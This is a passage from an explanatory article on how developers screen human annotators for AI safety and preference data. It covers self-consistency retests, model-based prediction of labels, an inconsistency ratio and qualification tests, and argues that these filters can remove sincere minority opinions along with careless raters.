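If everyone has the same p, people disagree with each other only as often as they disagree with themselves, so the gap is zero. If the group is evenly split between two fixed opinions, everyone repeats every answer but two randomly chosen people agree only half the time, so the gap is 50 points. The hate speech annotators' gap of 10 points is much closer to the first case. Two annotators disagreed on 35.8% of labels, and a single annotator disagreed with their own earlier answer on 25.5%, which is more than two-thirds of the rate between annotators. The gap may understate lasting differences, because some people may have sincerely changed their minds during the wait.

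A dissenting label, even from a careful annotator, may be an answer that the same person would not give again. The majority can change too. Abercrombie and colleagues found that the majority label stayed the same on 88.4% of items, so on about one text in nine, people in the minority in one round would have been in the majority in the next without changing their answers. A developer who wants to know whether someone holds a minority opinion needs more than one answer from them, either to the same item or to several similar ones.

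Self-agreement varied widely between annotators, from 20.0% to 91.6%. The lowest score is too low for random clicking, which would give about 50% on a question with two answers. Confusing the two buttons in one round is also an unlikely explanation, because that annotator should have failed the attention checks. The annotator may have applied a very strict standard in one round and a very lenient one in the other, so that only the clear-cut examples got the same label twice. Without this annotator, the average self-agreement would have been about 77%.

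Images give similar results. Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, asked people how likely it was, from 0% to 100%, that a still image came from a video of an event such as a wedding. They had already used a pilot to exclude people who ignored the instructions. After five months, five of the most prolific annotators each rated 60 images they had rated before. Their new ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.788 with their old ones, while different annotators' ratings had a correlation of 0.673.

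Sanders and colleagues point out that even two identical annotators would therefore differ somewhat in their ratings. Psychologists usually correct for this by dividing the correlation between people by their correlation with themselves. Here that gives 0.673 / 0.788, or 0.85. The annotators' underlying judgements were probably more alike than their ratings, though still not the same.

### Retests of preference data

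There is much less evidence about preferences between chatbot responses. The clearest retest comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies whether people like a chatbot to use what it knows about them. Participants compared two answers to a question they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They chose from five options, ranging from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again.

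They favored the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. Choosing at random among the five options would have given 40%, because a tie on the second occasion counted as a failure to repeat. People who first called a response "much better" favored it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it "slightly better". Weak preferences ought to be less stable, but with samples this small, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

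The developers then kept only the "much better" judgements for their experiments on predicting preferences, which left 291 of the 673 that favored one response. This may have discarded useful information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that choosing A over B in 75% of contexts can be a weak preference worth training on. Someone with that preference would repeat their choice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Someone who favors one response by 70 to 30 would repeat their choice 58% of the time, about the rate for "slightly better" judgements, so a genuine but mild preference can look very much like indifference on a retest.

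Larger retests of preference data are hard to find because developers rarely ask the same person to judge the same response twice. PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, is an exception that happens to include some exact repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines 44 cases in which someone gave an identical exchange two scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

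The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases, including all 18 that involved greetings or other small talk, the person had no real preference to report. In another 14, they thought the person had formed an opinion on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer that a reader could reasonably consider either balanced or evasive, about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers suspected confusion or inattention in only four cases, such as when someone gave 91 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message. These interpretations are based mostly on the content of the exchanges, since nobody asked the annotators what they were thinking. But they make it plausible that a careful person might fail a retest because some items give people nothing to have an opinion about.

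The 44 cases can't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The paper's wider counts don't establish the rate either. In one count, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), and in another, with the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 were (55%). The threshold applied to users' prompts, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the other 71, people may have given different scores because the responses differed.

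### How many repeats a score needs

Suppose honest annotators repeat themselves 75% of the time, as in the two larger studies, and coin-flippers do so 50% of the time. A developer shows each person *n* items twice and sets a pass mark. If someone repeats each answer with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of exactly *k* matches is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding up the terms below or above the pass mark gives the error rates.

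| Repeats | Matches needed to pass | Honest annotators who fail | Coin-flippers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 22% | 17% |
| 20 | 13 | 10% | 13% |
| 40 | 26 | 5% | 4% |

The chance that an annotator who fails is a coin-flipper also depends on how many coin-flippers there are. Suppose 15 of 100 annotators are coin-flippers, the same share as the raters rejected in DICES-350. With 20 repeats, about 13 coin-flippers and 9 honest annotators would fail. With 10 repeats, about 12 coin-flippers and 19 honest annotators would fail, so a developer who removed everyone who failed would remove mostly honest people. The test works even less well on preference data. If honest annotators repeat only 68% of their choices, 29% of them would fail with 20 repeats.

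Scores from so few repeats are also a poor way to rank honest annotators. In *Consistency is Key*, individual scores ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Each person had labeled 200 items twice, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the real differences between these people were small. With 20 repeats, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of almost 10 points. The hate speech annotators varied far more, so a short retest would be more likely to identify the most and least consistent among them.

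A developer can detect random clicking more reliably with the same number of repeats by choosing clearer items. If honest people repeat themselves 90% of the time on those items, a test with 20 repeats and a pass mark of 15 would fail about 1% of them and pass about 2% of coin-flippers. This departs from the advice to draw repeats at random, and the developer would learn little about whether someone's views on disputed replies are stable. Testing for both requires two sets of repeats, one of clear items to detect random clicking and one of disputed items to see which opinions are stable.

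## Using self-consistency to decide whom to keep

A developer can decide whom to keep by checking how often annotators give the same answer when asked again, without comparing their answers with the majority's. This assumes that sincere opinions are stable over short intervals, so someone who finds a reply harmful today will still find it harmful in two weeks. It also assumes that careless answers are not stable, because a person who hasn't read the reply has no opinion of it to repeat. If both assumptions hold, annotators who keep contradicting themselves are probably careless, and those who repeat themselves are probably sincere, however few people share their views.

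*ARTICLE* (Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of annotators this could protect. Suppose annotators from two countries at war label texts about the fighting, and most are from one side. The two groups may disagree even on a question as simple as who is winning. A filter based on agreement would remove the smaller group, while one based on self-consistency could keep both.

Suppose the invented panel labels its ten replies again after two weeks. If N, who sees harm where others don't, has a settled opinion, N will mark the same three replies unsafe and pass. R clicks "unsafe" on a random 40% of replies, so R's new labels will match the earlier ones only about 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). Self-consistency therefore ranks N above R, which none of the agreement scores did. But F, who marks everything safe, also gets a perfect score.

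The second premise is false for F and for anyone who follows a shortcut such as always choosing the longer response, so a high self-consistency score is weak evidence of care. The first premise is only roughly true, since careful people changed about a quarter of their answers in the retests. A low score is therefore a sign of carelessness only if careful people score higher on the same items.

### Predicting the rest of an annotator's labels

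Most existing datasets contain no repeated items. Dutta and colleagues get round this by asking whether a language model can predict an annotator's labels from a few examples. They assume that someone who labels similar comments alike will be easy to predict. Their method, ARTICLE, works as follows:

1. Put ten of the annotator's labels, chosen at random, into a prompt for Mistral-7B-instruct, a small language model.
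2. Ask the model to predict whether the same person called each of their remaining comments offensive.
3. Score the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For the label "offensive", it is 2h / (2h + f + m), where h counts the offensive labels that the model predicted, f its false alarms and m the offensive labels it missed.
4. Remove the annotator if F1 is below a threshold, k.

Dutta and colleagues tested this on 20,000 social media comments from the Toxicity Ratings dataset and on VOICED, which has 2,338 YouTube comments labeled by 726 people. They compared thresholds of 0.35, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6 with removing nobody, and used 0.45 for their main results. At that threshold they kept about 70% of annotators in the first dataset and 55% in the second, along with more than 80% of the comments in each.

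They then combined the remaining labels separately for Democrats, Republicans and Independents, and had Mistral predict each group's combined label from 15 examples. For comparison, they repeated this step with annotators chosen by CrowdTruth's agreement-based quality score. The table gives the F1 of the group predictions.

| Group | Toxicity Ratings, CrowdTruth | Toxicity Ratings, ARTICLE | VOICED, CrowdTruth | VOICED, ARTICLE |
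|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.669 | 0.696 | 0.449 | 0.616 |
| Republicans | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.435 | 0.605 |
| Independents | 0.665 | 0.696 | 0.453 | 0.557 |

ARTICLE did better every time, and by a wide margin on VOICED. But Mistral was used both to choose the annotators and in the final test. Removing annotators whose labels a model predicts poorly should make the remaining labels easier for that model to predict, whether or not those annotators were careless. A test on data with known spammers, such as DICES-350, would be more informative.

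The individual scores are also noisy. In Toxicity Ratings, annotators worked on sets of 20 comments, so for someone who labeled one set, the model had only ten labels left to predict. If such a person flipped a coin for every comment and the model predicted "offensive" for half of them, their F1 would reach 0.45 more than half the time. So the 30% of annotators whom the method removed probably include many careful people, and it could have kept many who clicked at random.

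Some of Dutta and colleagues' examples of inconsistency are more convincing than others. One annotator labeled a friendly remark about former art students offensive and a comment containing a racial slur inoffensive. It is hard to think of an opinion that explains both labels, although the annotator might have mixed up the buttons. Another annotator labeled one comment offensive and a second inoffensive, though both opposed government control of abortion. The first also called rioting over the issue ridiculous, while the second insulted the religious right. Dutta and colleagues treat the different labels as a contradiction, but a committed supporter of abortion rights might give both.

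A language model may also predict some groups better than others. The method generally removed a smaller share of Democrats than of Republicans or Independents. Either the Republicans and Independents were less consistent or the model represented their views less accurately, and we can't tell which from the retention rates. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that a model's biases could affect the scores and that they have no robust way to separate justified disagreement from inconsistency.

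In support of the method, the paper shows that different models flag similar people. When Mistral and another model, Llama 3, each flagged the lower-scoring half of the Toxicity Ratings annotators, about three-quarters of the people flagged by one were also flagged by the other, compared with the half expected by chance. A quirk of Mistral's therefore probably doesn't explain who gets flagged, but a blind spot that both models share still could.

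*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a reason to suspect such blind spots. A language model judge predicted only 59.6% of users' strong preferences between two chatbot responses, even with access to personal details about the users. It also favored personalized responses much more often than the users did. A reward model trained on other users' choices predicted 72.8%, so the preferences had a pattern that the judge missed.

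Rare opinions are also harder for a model to predict. It can predict a common opinion without any examples, but it has to infer an unusual one from the ten examples it gets. If N's ten labels don't reveal what N considers harmful, N will look inconsistent. Having annotators label some items twice would show whether the prediction model caused this. If Republicans repeat their own labels as often as Democrats do but are harder to predict, the developer should distrust the predictions.

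### Estimating attention from repeated answers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, do use repeated items, and they work out how much each repeat can tell a developer. In their model, an annotator compares a share η of response pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. Even a careful annotator may answer differently the second time, with probability δ/2. The chance of getting the same answer twice is then

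η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If careful answers never change (δ = 0), someone who is careful 80% of the time will repeat 90% of their answers.

The usual alternative is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. In the same model, the annotator and the expert agree with probability

1/2 + ηc/2

where c is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½) over all pairs, p is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first response, and q is the chance that the expert does. When both strongly prefer the same response, the product is close to 1. When a pair is a toss-up, it is close to 0, and agreeing with the expert says almost nothing about how carefully the annotator worked.

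Liu and colleagues show that a repeat is more informative than an expert's label when 1 − δ is greater than c, that is, when careful annotators agree with themselves more often than with the expert. Abercrombie and colleagues' hate speech annotators meet this condition if an expert would have agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. They repeated 74.5% of their own labels and matched each other on 64.2%, which gives 0.49 for 1 − δ and 0.28 for c. The number of checks needed for a given precision depends on the square of these figures, so a developer would need about three expert labels to learn as much as from one repeat.

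Expert checking looks expensive even under favorable assumptions. Liu and colleagues calculate that, on three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 labels to tell a fully careful annotator from a less careful one with reasonable confidence. The fourth dataset needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert might have to review several hundred of them every week, and it might make as much sense for the developer to pay the expert to do the labeling instead.

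Repeats are less useful when careful people often change their minds. Liu and colleagues tried several values of δ, but in one set of simulations they set it at 0.02, so that careful annotators repeated 99% of their answers. The retests suggest that δ is closer to 0.5. At that level, a fully careful annotator repeats 75% of their answers, and so does someone with perfectly stable opinions who flips a coin for half the pairs. No number of repeats can distinguish these two annotators, because the formula contains only the product of η and 1 − δ.

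A developer can mistake honest uncertainty for carelessness unless they repeat clear pairs as well as close ones. Suppose careful annotators repeat 95% of their answers on clear pairs and 60% on close ones. Someone who flips a coin half the time will repeat about 73% of their answers on clear pairs and 55% on close ones, so the clear pairs distinguish the two much better. A developer can also let people say that they are unsure. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants answered "about the same" in 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks. If they had been forced to choose, many of those answers might have changed on a retest.

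The formula also assumes that an annotator who is careful the first time is careful the second time too. If attention instead varies independently between the two answers, both are careful only η² of the time. Someone who is careful on 80% of occasions would then repeat 82% of their answers, and a developer using the formula would conclude that they were careful only 64% of the time.

Liu and colleagues want developers to pay annotators for consistency, either with a bonus for reaching a set threshold or with pay that rises with every repeated answer. This might discourage random answering, the only kind of carelessness in their model. But annotators who learned of the scheme could earn the maximum by always choosing the longer response, and swapping the positions of the responses wouldn't reveal that they were doing this.

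### Annotators who are consistent for the wrong reasons

Careful annotators can also be self-consistent while interpreting the same question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Their disagreement over the word's meaning would look like a difference in values.

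This limits what self-consistency can show, but it isn't a reason to remove any of the three annotators. The developer needs to change the question instead. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they understand the criteria, and replacing broad terms with specific ones such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written". If annotators still disagree when they are answering the same question, the disagreement is more likely to be about values.

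Annotators who paste in answers from a chatbot are a harder problem, because their labels may be very stable without reflecting any person's opinion. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of crowd workers used language models for a writing task. The share may be lower for clicking "safe" or "unsafe", since that takes less effort than asking a chatbot. But ARTICLE would probably rate these annotators highly, because a language model should be able to predict another model's answers easily.

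Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, looked for a difference between human and machine consistency that might expose such answers. Shvets divided translations of three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven story roles, such as "exchange" or "return", annotating each myth three times at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Three families of language models (Claude Opus, Gemini and Qwen) did the same task ten times each.

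The table shows Shvets's agreement with earlier attempts, measured by kappa. The gap is the kappa for segment boundaries minus the kappa for labels.

| Myth | Shvets, boundaries | Shvets, labels | Shvets, gap | Claude Opus, gap | Gemini, gap | Qwen, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inanna and Enki | 0.731 | 0.291 | 0.440 | −0.095 | −0.178 | 0.084 |
| Inanna's Descent | 0.655 | 0.203 | 0.452 | 0.160 | 0.032 | 0.106 |
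| Gudea Cylinders | 0.465 | 0.168 | 0.298 | 0.065 | 0.291 | 0.077 |

Shvets divided the myths at similar points each time but often changed the labels. The models repeated their labels much more reliably, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85. In two of the myths, Shvets also tended to start the same label one step earlier or later on different attempts, while the models more often started it in the same place. Shvets proposes using both patterns to detect machine-written annotations.

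The study had only one human reader, Shvets, and three attempts per myth, so it can't show what people in general do. Shvets also invented the labels. The models repeated the task almost immediately, while Shvets waited weeks or months between attempts, which probably explains some of the difference in label stability. Timing doesn't explain the gap between boundaries and labels, because Shvets produced both in the same sessions. But Gemini's gap on the Gudea Cylinders was almost as large as Shvets's, so a developer who tested only one text could easily confuse Gemini with Shvets.

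The check would be hard to use on safety or preference data, where annotators usually give one label and mark no boundaries. If a developer treated labels as suspicious just because they were very stable, N would be at risk again, because someone with a firm minority opinion should also give the same answers every time.

### Careful people without a settled opinion

Psychologists object to the first premise on more basic grounds, because a sincere person may have no opinion to repeat. A non-attitude is an answer someone gives without having a view, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Krosnick's research showing that survey results change dramatically when people can answer "I don't know".

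A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues credit the idea to Slovic and give several examples from psychology. People sometimes choose A over B but then rate B higher. They also choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. In such cases, a small change in wording can change even a careful person's answer.

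Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that asked for essentially the same thing in different words. An annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the equivalent request.

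Inattention could also explain that pair of ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt it, because the dataset's creators had excluded everyone who failed an attention check and the remaining annotators clearly separated harmless requests from dangerous ones. But there were only three checks, and someone who pays attention 90% of the time has at least a 73% chance of passing all three. The checks would remove people who ignore the task but keep most who occasionally lose focus.

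If some careful people have no settled view of an item, it is best to discount the item rather than remove the person. An annotator who rates greetings erratically may still have firm views about self-harm. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight during training both to inconsistent annotators and to items on which many people contradict themselves. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. For constructed preferences, they recommend improving the question and interpreting the answers cautiously, since even an unstable answer can show what a person cares about.

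### The inconsistency ratio

PluriHarms has no repeated requests, so Ghafouri and colleagues also devised a score that compares an annotator's ratings across a whole theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They had three language models assign themes to the requests and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. Then, for each annotator and each theme in which that person had rated at least five requests, they calculated

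inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance of the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random

A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates requests on the same theme more similarly than randomly selected requests. A ratio around 1 means the theme makes no difference, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Most annotators had an average ratio below 1.

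Annotators' age, politics, education and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio in either PluriHarms or PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings with some exact repeats. The scores also didn't form separate clusters of good and bad annotators, so any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

For their main result, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the PluriHarms annotators at the median ratio. The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average. They then compared simulated panels of five annotators drawn from everyone with panels drawn from each half. A request was labeled harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority label on 18.6% of requests.

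This many labels could change because the requests were chosen to be borderline. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They then selected 150 versions, aiming to take 64% from the middle three levels, and 100 people rated all of them. If opinion on a request is almost evenly divided, removing the more lenient half of the annotators can easily change the majority.

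The headline figures probably overstate the effect of the filter. In Ghafouri and colleagues' detailed results, 17 of 150 requests (11.3%) changed label when only the consistent half voted, and another 11 changed when only the inconsistent half voted. Adding the two gives 18.7%, close to the reported figure, but a developer would apply only one of these filters. Similarly, the two halves differ by 13.2 points, but removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

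### Noise removed or opinions lost

Even 11.3% is a large change to safety data, and if the labels followed the average ratings, the change was mostly in one direction. One explanation is that the filter removed errors. An annotator who keeps overlooking the dangerous part of a request will give some harmful requests low ratings. This would lower their average and make their ratings within a theme more variable, which matches what Ghafouri and colleagues found.

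A coherent but more lenient opinion would produce the same pattern. Annotators in PluriHarms were divided over a question about which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm. Suppose one person gives every request about self-harm a high rating because of the topic, while another rates the academic question as harmless and a request for practical instructions as very harmful. The second person has read more closely, but has a lower average rating and a higher inconsistency ratio.

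In an extreme case, the ratio ranks a careful annotator below someone who clicks at random. Suppose every theme has five requests of increasing severity, and a careful annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Because each theme covers the full range, the ratings vary slightly more within a theme than in a random selection, so the ratio is a little above 1. Random ratings have an expected ratio of 1. An annotator who read only the topic, and gave 90 to everything about self-harm and 10 to everything about spam, would have a ratio of 0.

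Widespread carelessness is also less likely because the annotators were screened. Li and colleagues had excluded the eight of 108 participants who failed an attention check. On clear test cases, the remaining 100 rated harmful requests 92 on average and harmless ones 7. A filter that removes half of such a group will almost certainly remove many careful people. The shift therefore looks more like the result of removing real opinions than of removing noise, though it could well be some of each.

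The lack of a link to people's backgrounds doesn't settle the question, because lenient opinions may be spread across all groups. Li and colleagues found that traits such as education, gender and politics explained only about 2% of the variation in the harm ratings themselves.

Removing a random half of the annotators and counting the labels that change would show how many of the 17 changes to attribute to chance and how many to the ratio. With 100 annotators, the share who call a request harmful typically differs by about 5 percentage points between a random half and the whole group. If 52% of all annotators call a request harmful, the majority would therefore change in about a third of random halves.

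The existing data also allow a rough test of whether the ratio picks out people who contradict themselves. On the three pairs of equivalent requests, 47 pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. If most of those came from the half of annotators with high ratios, the case for noise would be stronger. If the two halves contributed about equally, the ratio is probably measuring something else, such as how much attention people pay to severity. With only three pairs of requests, neither result would be conclusive.

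The best evidence would come from having both halves rate the same requests again after a few weeks. If the annotators with high ratios repeat their ratings as closely as the others do and are still more lenient, the filter would have removed a stable opinion. If their ratings change much more than the others' do, even on requests whose harmfulness is obvious, many of them were probably careless. If their ratings change mainly on borderline requests, they may be unsure, and the developer could collect more ratings of those requests without removing anyone.

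Training a reward model on the filtered data would be a less reliable test. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. A model tested only on the remaining annotators could score higher simply because their opinions are more similar. To rule this out, the developer would also have to test the model on the removed annotators' repeated ratings.

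## Qualification rounds and questions with known answers

Agreement scores and repeated items both require a batch of labels from each annotator. Developers can also test annotators before the work begins, with questions whose answers they have chosen in advance. A well-made test stops fixed spammers, whom the other two methods often miss. But the developer decides which answers are right, so a candidate who sincerely disagrees may be rejected before labeling anything.

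### From platform filters to hidden questions

Screening usually starts with a crowdwork platform's records of its workers. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for people who could rate summaries of documents. They accepted only Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%, a measure that counts rejections regardless of the reason. The minimum approval rate was 95% for *Whose View of Safety?* and 80% for *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), whose participants came from a pool that Prolific had already qualified for AI work.

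Other filters concern a person's background. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited only native English speakers because the task was difficult. *Whose View of Safety?* required raters to have at least a technical or community college education and to have opted in to studies with harmful content. Requiring the opt-in is a reasonable way to protect people, but those who find violent images most upsetting are probably the least likely to opt in, so the raters may be harder to shock than the public whose views the dataset should represent.

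Training comes next. Zhang, Mille and colleagues showed candidates worked examples and had them summarise the instructions in their own words. For *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, a 2021 study of how to collect difficult reading questions, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues gave candidates two quizzes and explained the answers only to the first, so the second could serve as a test. Some developers follow the test with a longer trial to see who can sustain the work. Once the real labeling starts, they can mix in gold questions and attention checks.

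Few projects report using all of these stages. Of the roughly 140 hate speech datasets in *Web(er) of Hate*, 13 had onboarding training, 12 tested their annotators and 10 selected people by criteria such as approval rate.

### Testing attention, rules and judgement

A test question can check whether candidates are reading, whether they know the rules or whether they share the developer's judgement. An instruction to choose a particular label checks only reading, as do the attention tests in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In one example, a user requests an essay for a school science project, and only one response is an essay. The others are a recipe, a joke and a text about a Mediterranean cruise. A candidate's values are unlikely to explain choosing the recipe.

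A question about whether "unsafe" refers to the chatbot's reply or the user's request tests whether a candidate knows the rules, and a candidate who gets it wrong can learn the right answer. A question about whether a joke is offensive tests judgement, so a "wrong" answer may mean only that the candidate and the developer disagree.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes a qualification test that excluded one person for each kind of failure. Candidates read German TikTok comments and decided whether each one referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively. One candidate was excluded for passing only two of three attention checks, below the 80% cutoff. With three checks, that cutoff requires candidates to pass all of them, so a careful person who passes each check 95% of the time would be excluded 14% of the time.

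The other candidate passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the rest on the question about negative portrayal. This person may have misunderstood the question or had a different idea of what counts as negative. The six people who stayed disagreed on this question too. They all thought one comment referred to immigrants, but split four to two on whether it portrayed them negatively. A few written explanations from the excluded candidate would have been better evidence than the kappa.

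Developers who take their gold answers from the majority can unintentionally turn a reading check into a test of judgement. If a developer used replies 1, 2, 8 and 9 from the invented panel as gold questions, with the majority's labels as the answers, the strict annotator M would get all four right and the random spammer R would get three. N, who sincerely judges different replies to be harmful, would get two, the same as the fixed spammer F.

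Using only unanimously labeled items as checks helps, but less than one might expect. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) took two of its four attention checks from posts that every annotator in every country had labeled alike, and kept only people who passed all four. If one person in ten would label a post differently, ten annotators will still be unanimous about it 35% of the time. An eleventh annotator who holds the minority view might then fail a check based on that post.

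### A Needle in a Haystack

Zhang, Mille and colleagues reported in unusual detail how many people each stage of screening removed. In their qualification test, candidates read three documents, each with a summary, and rated each summary yes or no on six qualities. These included grammar, faithfulness to the document and whether the summary captured the most important information. The researchers compared the 18 ratings with their own and allowed one mistake. The last document came with an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers.

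| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Took the qualification test | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Made no more than one mistake in the ratings | 26 |
| Started the longer trial | 19 |
| Finished the longer trial | 12 |

The attention check appears to have worked well. Excluding the 62 people who failed it raised the average Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, from 0.25 to 0.41. The check did not measure agreement, so the increase is good evidence that many of these people were careless. Another 112 people, all of whom had followed the highlighted instruction, were then excluded based on their ratings.

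The longer trial had ten tasks, each with four summaries to rate from 1 to 10 for how well they captured the important information. The researchers chose this quality because they considered it the most subjective of the six. Candidates passed if they finished, whatever ratings they gave, so the trial could not remove anyone for an unusual opinion. It did select people willing to work for about an hour for $7.50. The whole process cost $514 including platform fees, or about $43 for each of the 12 people who passed.

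These 12 workers agreed with one another fairly well. In the trial, their best-matched pair had a kappa of 0.55, while no pair among three expert researchers exceeded 0.268. Zhang, Mille and colleagues conclude that the workers agreed better than the experts. Comparing the best pairs overstates the evidence for this, because 12 workers form 66 pairs and three experts form only three, so the workers had many more chances of a high score. The confidence interval for the workers' kappa, 0.09 to 0.42, also includes the experts' figure.

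The comparison with unscreened workers is much clearer. In a new task, workers scored how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. The eight screened workers who finished it had an alpha of 0.534. Alpha was 0.080 for 276 workers who passed only the platform filters, and 0.380 when the researchers used MACE afterwards to select the more competent of them.

The researchers then checked whether the screened workers were right by comparing their scores with experts' scores on 50 questions. The rank correlation was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to show whether the workers agreed with the experts fairly closely or contradicted them. The experts were an imperfect standard, since their own alpha was 0.52. But GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.83 with them on the same questions, so the experts' scores were not just noise. Zhang, Mille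 and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not guarantee correct answers.

The workers could have agreed closely and still been wrong if they made the same mistakes. A strict test also produces agreement on its questions, even if the answer key is wrong. Two people who each miss no more than one of 18 answers must agree on at least 16. High agreement among people who passed such a test is therefore weak evidence that the key was right.

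### How a pass mark selects opinions

Suppose a candidate's ratings match the tester's with probability p, independently for each question. With 18 questions and one mistake allowed, the chance of passing is

p¹⁸ + 18p¹⁷(1 − p)

where the first term is the chance of a perfect score and the second is the chance of exactly one mistake. The table compares this pass mark with a softer one of 14 out of 18.

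| How often the candidate matches the tester | Passes at 17 of 18 | Passes at 14 of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 45% | 97% |
| 85% | 22% | 88% |
| 70% | 1% | 33% |
| 50% (random clicking) | 0.007% | 1.5% |

Under the strict pass mark, a modest difference in views greatly affects who gets hired. Suppose 80 of 100 careful candidates match the tester 95% of the time, and the other 20, who hold a minority view, match 85% of the time. About 62 of the first group and between four and five of the second would pass, so the minority's share falls from 20% of candidates to about 7% of those who pass. With the softer pass mark, it falls only to 18%, and the test still rejects more than 98% of random clickers.

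In Zhang, Mille and colleagues' test, 26 of the 138 people who passed the attention check also passed the ratings. If all 138 were equally likely to match the researchers, that pass rate implies they matched about 84% of the time. The typical attentive candidate may therefore have failed despite agreeing with the researchers on about 15 of 18 ratings.

The formula assumes that every disagreement happens by chance, so it overestimates how often dissenters pass the test. A candidate with a settled opinion will disagree on the same questions every time. If the tester's answers conflict with that opinion on just two of the 18 questions, the candidate can't pass without giving answers they don't believe.

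The developer can't later measure how much minority opinion a qualification test removed, because the people who failed leave no labels beyond their test answers. If researchers instead remove annotators after the work is done, they can restore the deleted labels and see what changed, as the published DICES data allow. High agreement in the finished dataset will look like proof of quality, even if it's high only because the test excluded the people who would have disagreed.

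### Screening for chatbot and safety data

OpenAI used a judgement test in 2022 to choose the contractors for InstructGPT. The test measured candidates' agreement on sensitive texts and rankings, with a soft cutoff of 75%. Candidates wrote responses to delicate requests, and the researchers scored these responses from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. Candidates also named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so this question was an indirect way to cover more groups, though it relied on candidates' own assessments. The researchers made the final choice of contractors subjectively.

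A cutoff of 75% is much more forgiving than 17 out of 18. On a test of 20 questions, someone who matched the researchers 85% of the time would get at least 15 right in 93% of attempts. There is also some evidence that the screening did not narrow opinion much. Contractors who had never taken the test preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as strongly as those who had passed it. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so people with quite different values could have agreed on which model was better.

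Anthropic took a different approach in the same year. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), the company selected its most prolific crowdworkers and reported that it did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. This avoids excluding people for their opinions, but the most prolific workers may not be typical.

Companies have disclosed much less since then. Chalkidis surveyed the documents published for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, the latest from August 2025. OpenAI gave no further information on how it chose annotators for GPT-4 or later models. According to Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, outside platforms engage and manage its data workers. Google said it considered gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" projects, but did not explain how it trained or screened people. Nobody outside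 these companies can therefore tell whether their tests check reading or judgement.

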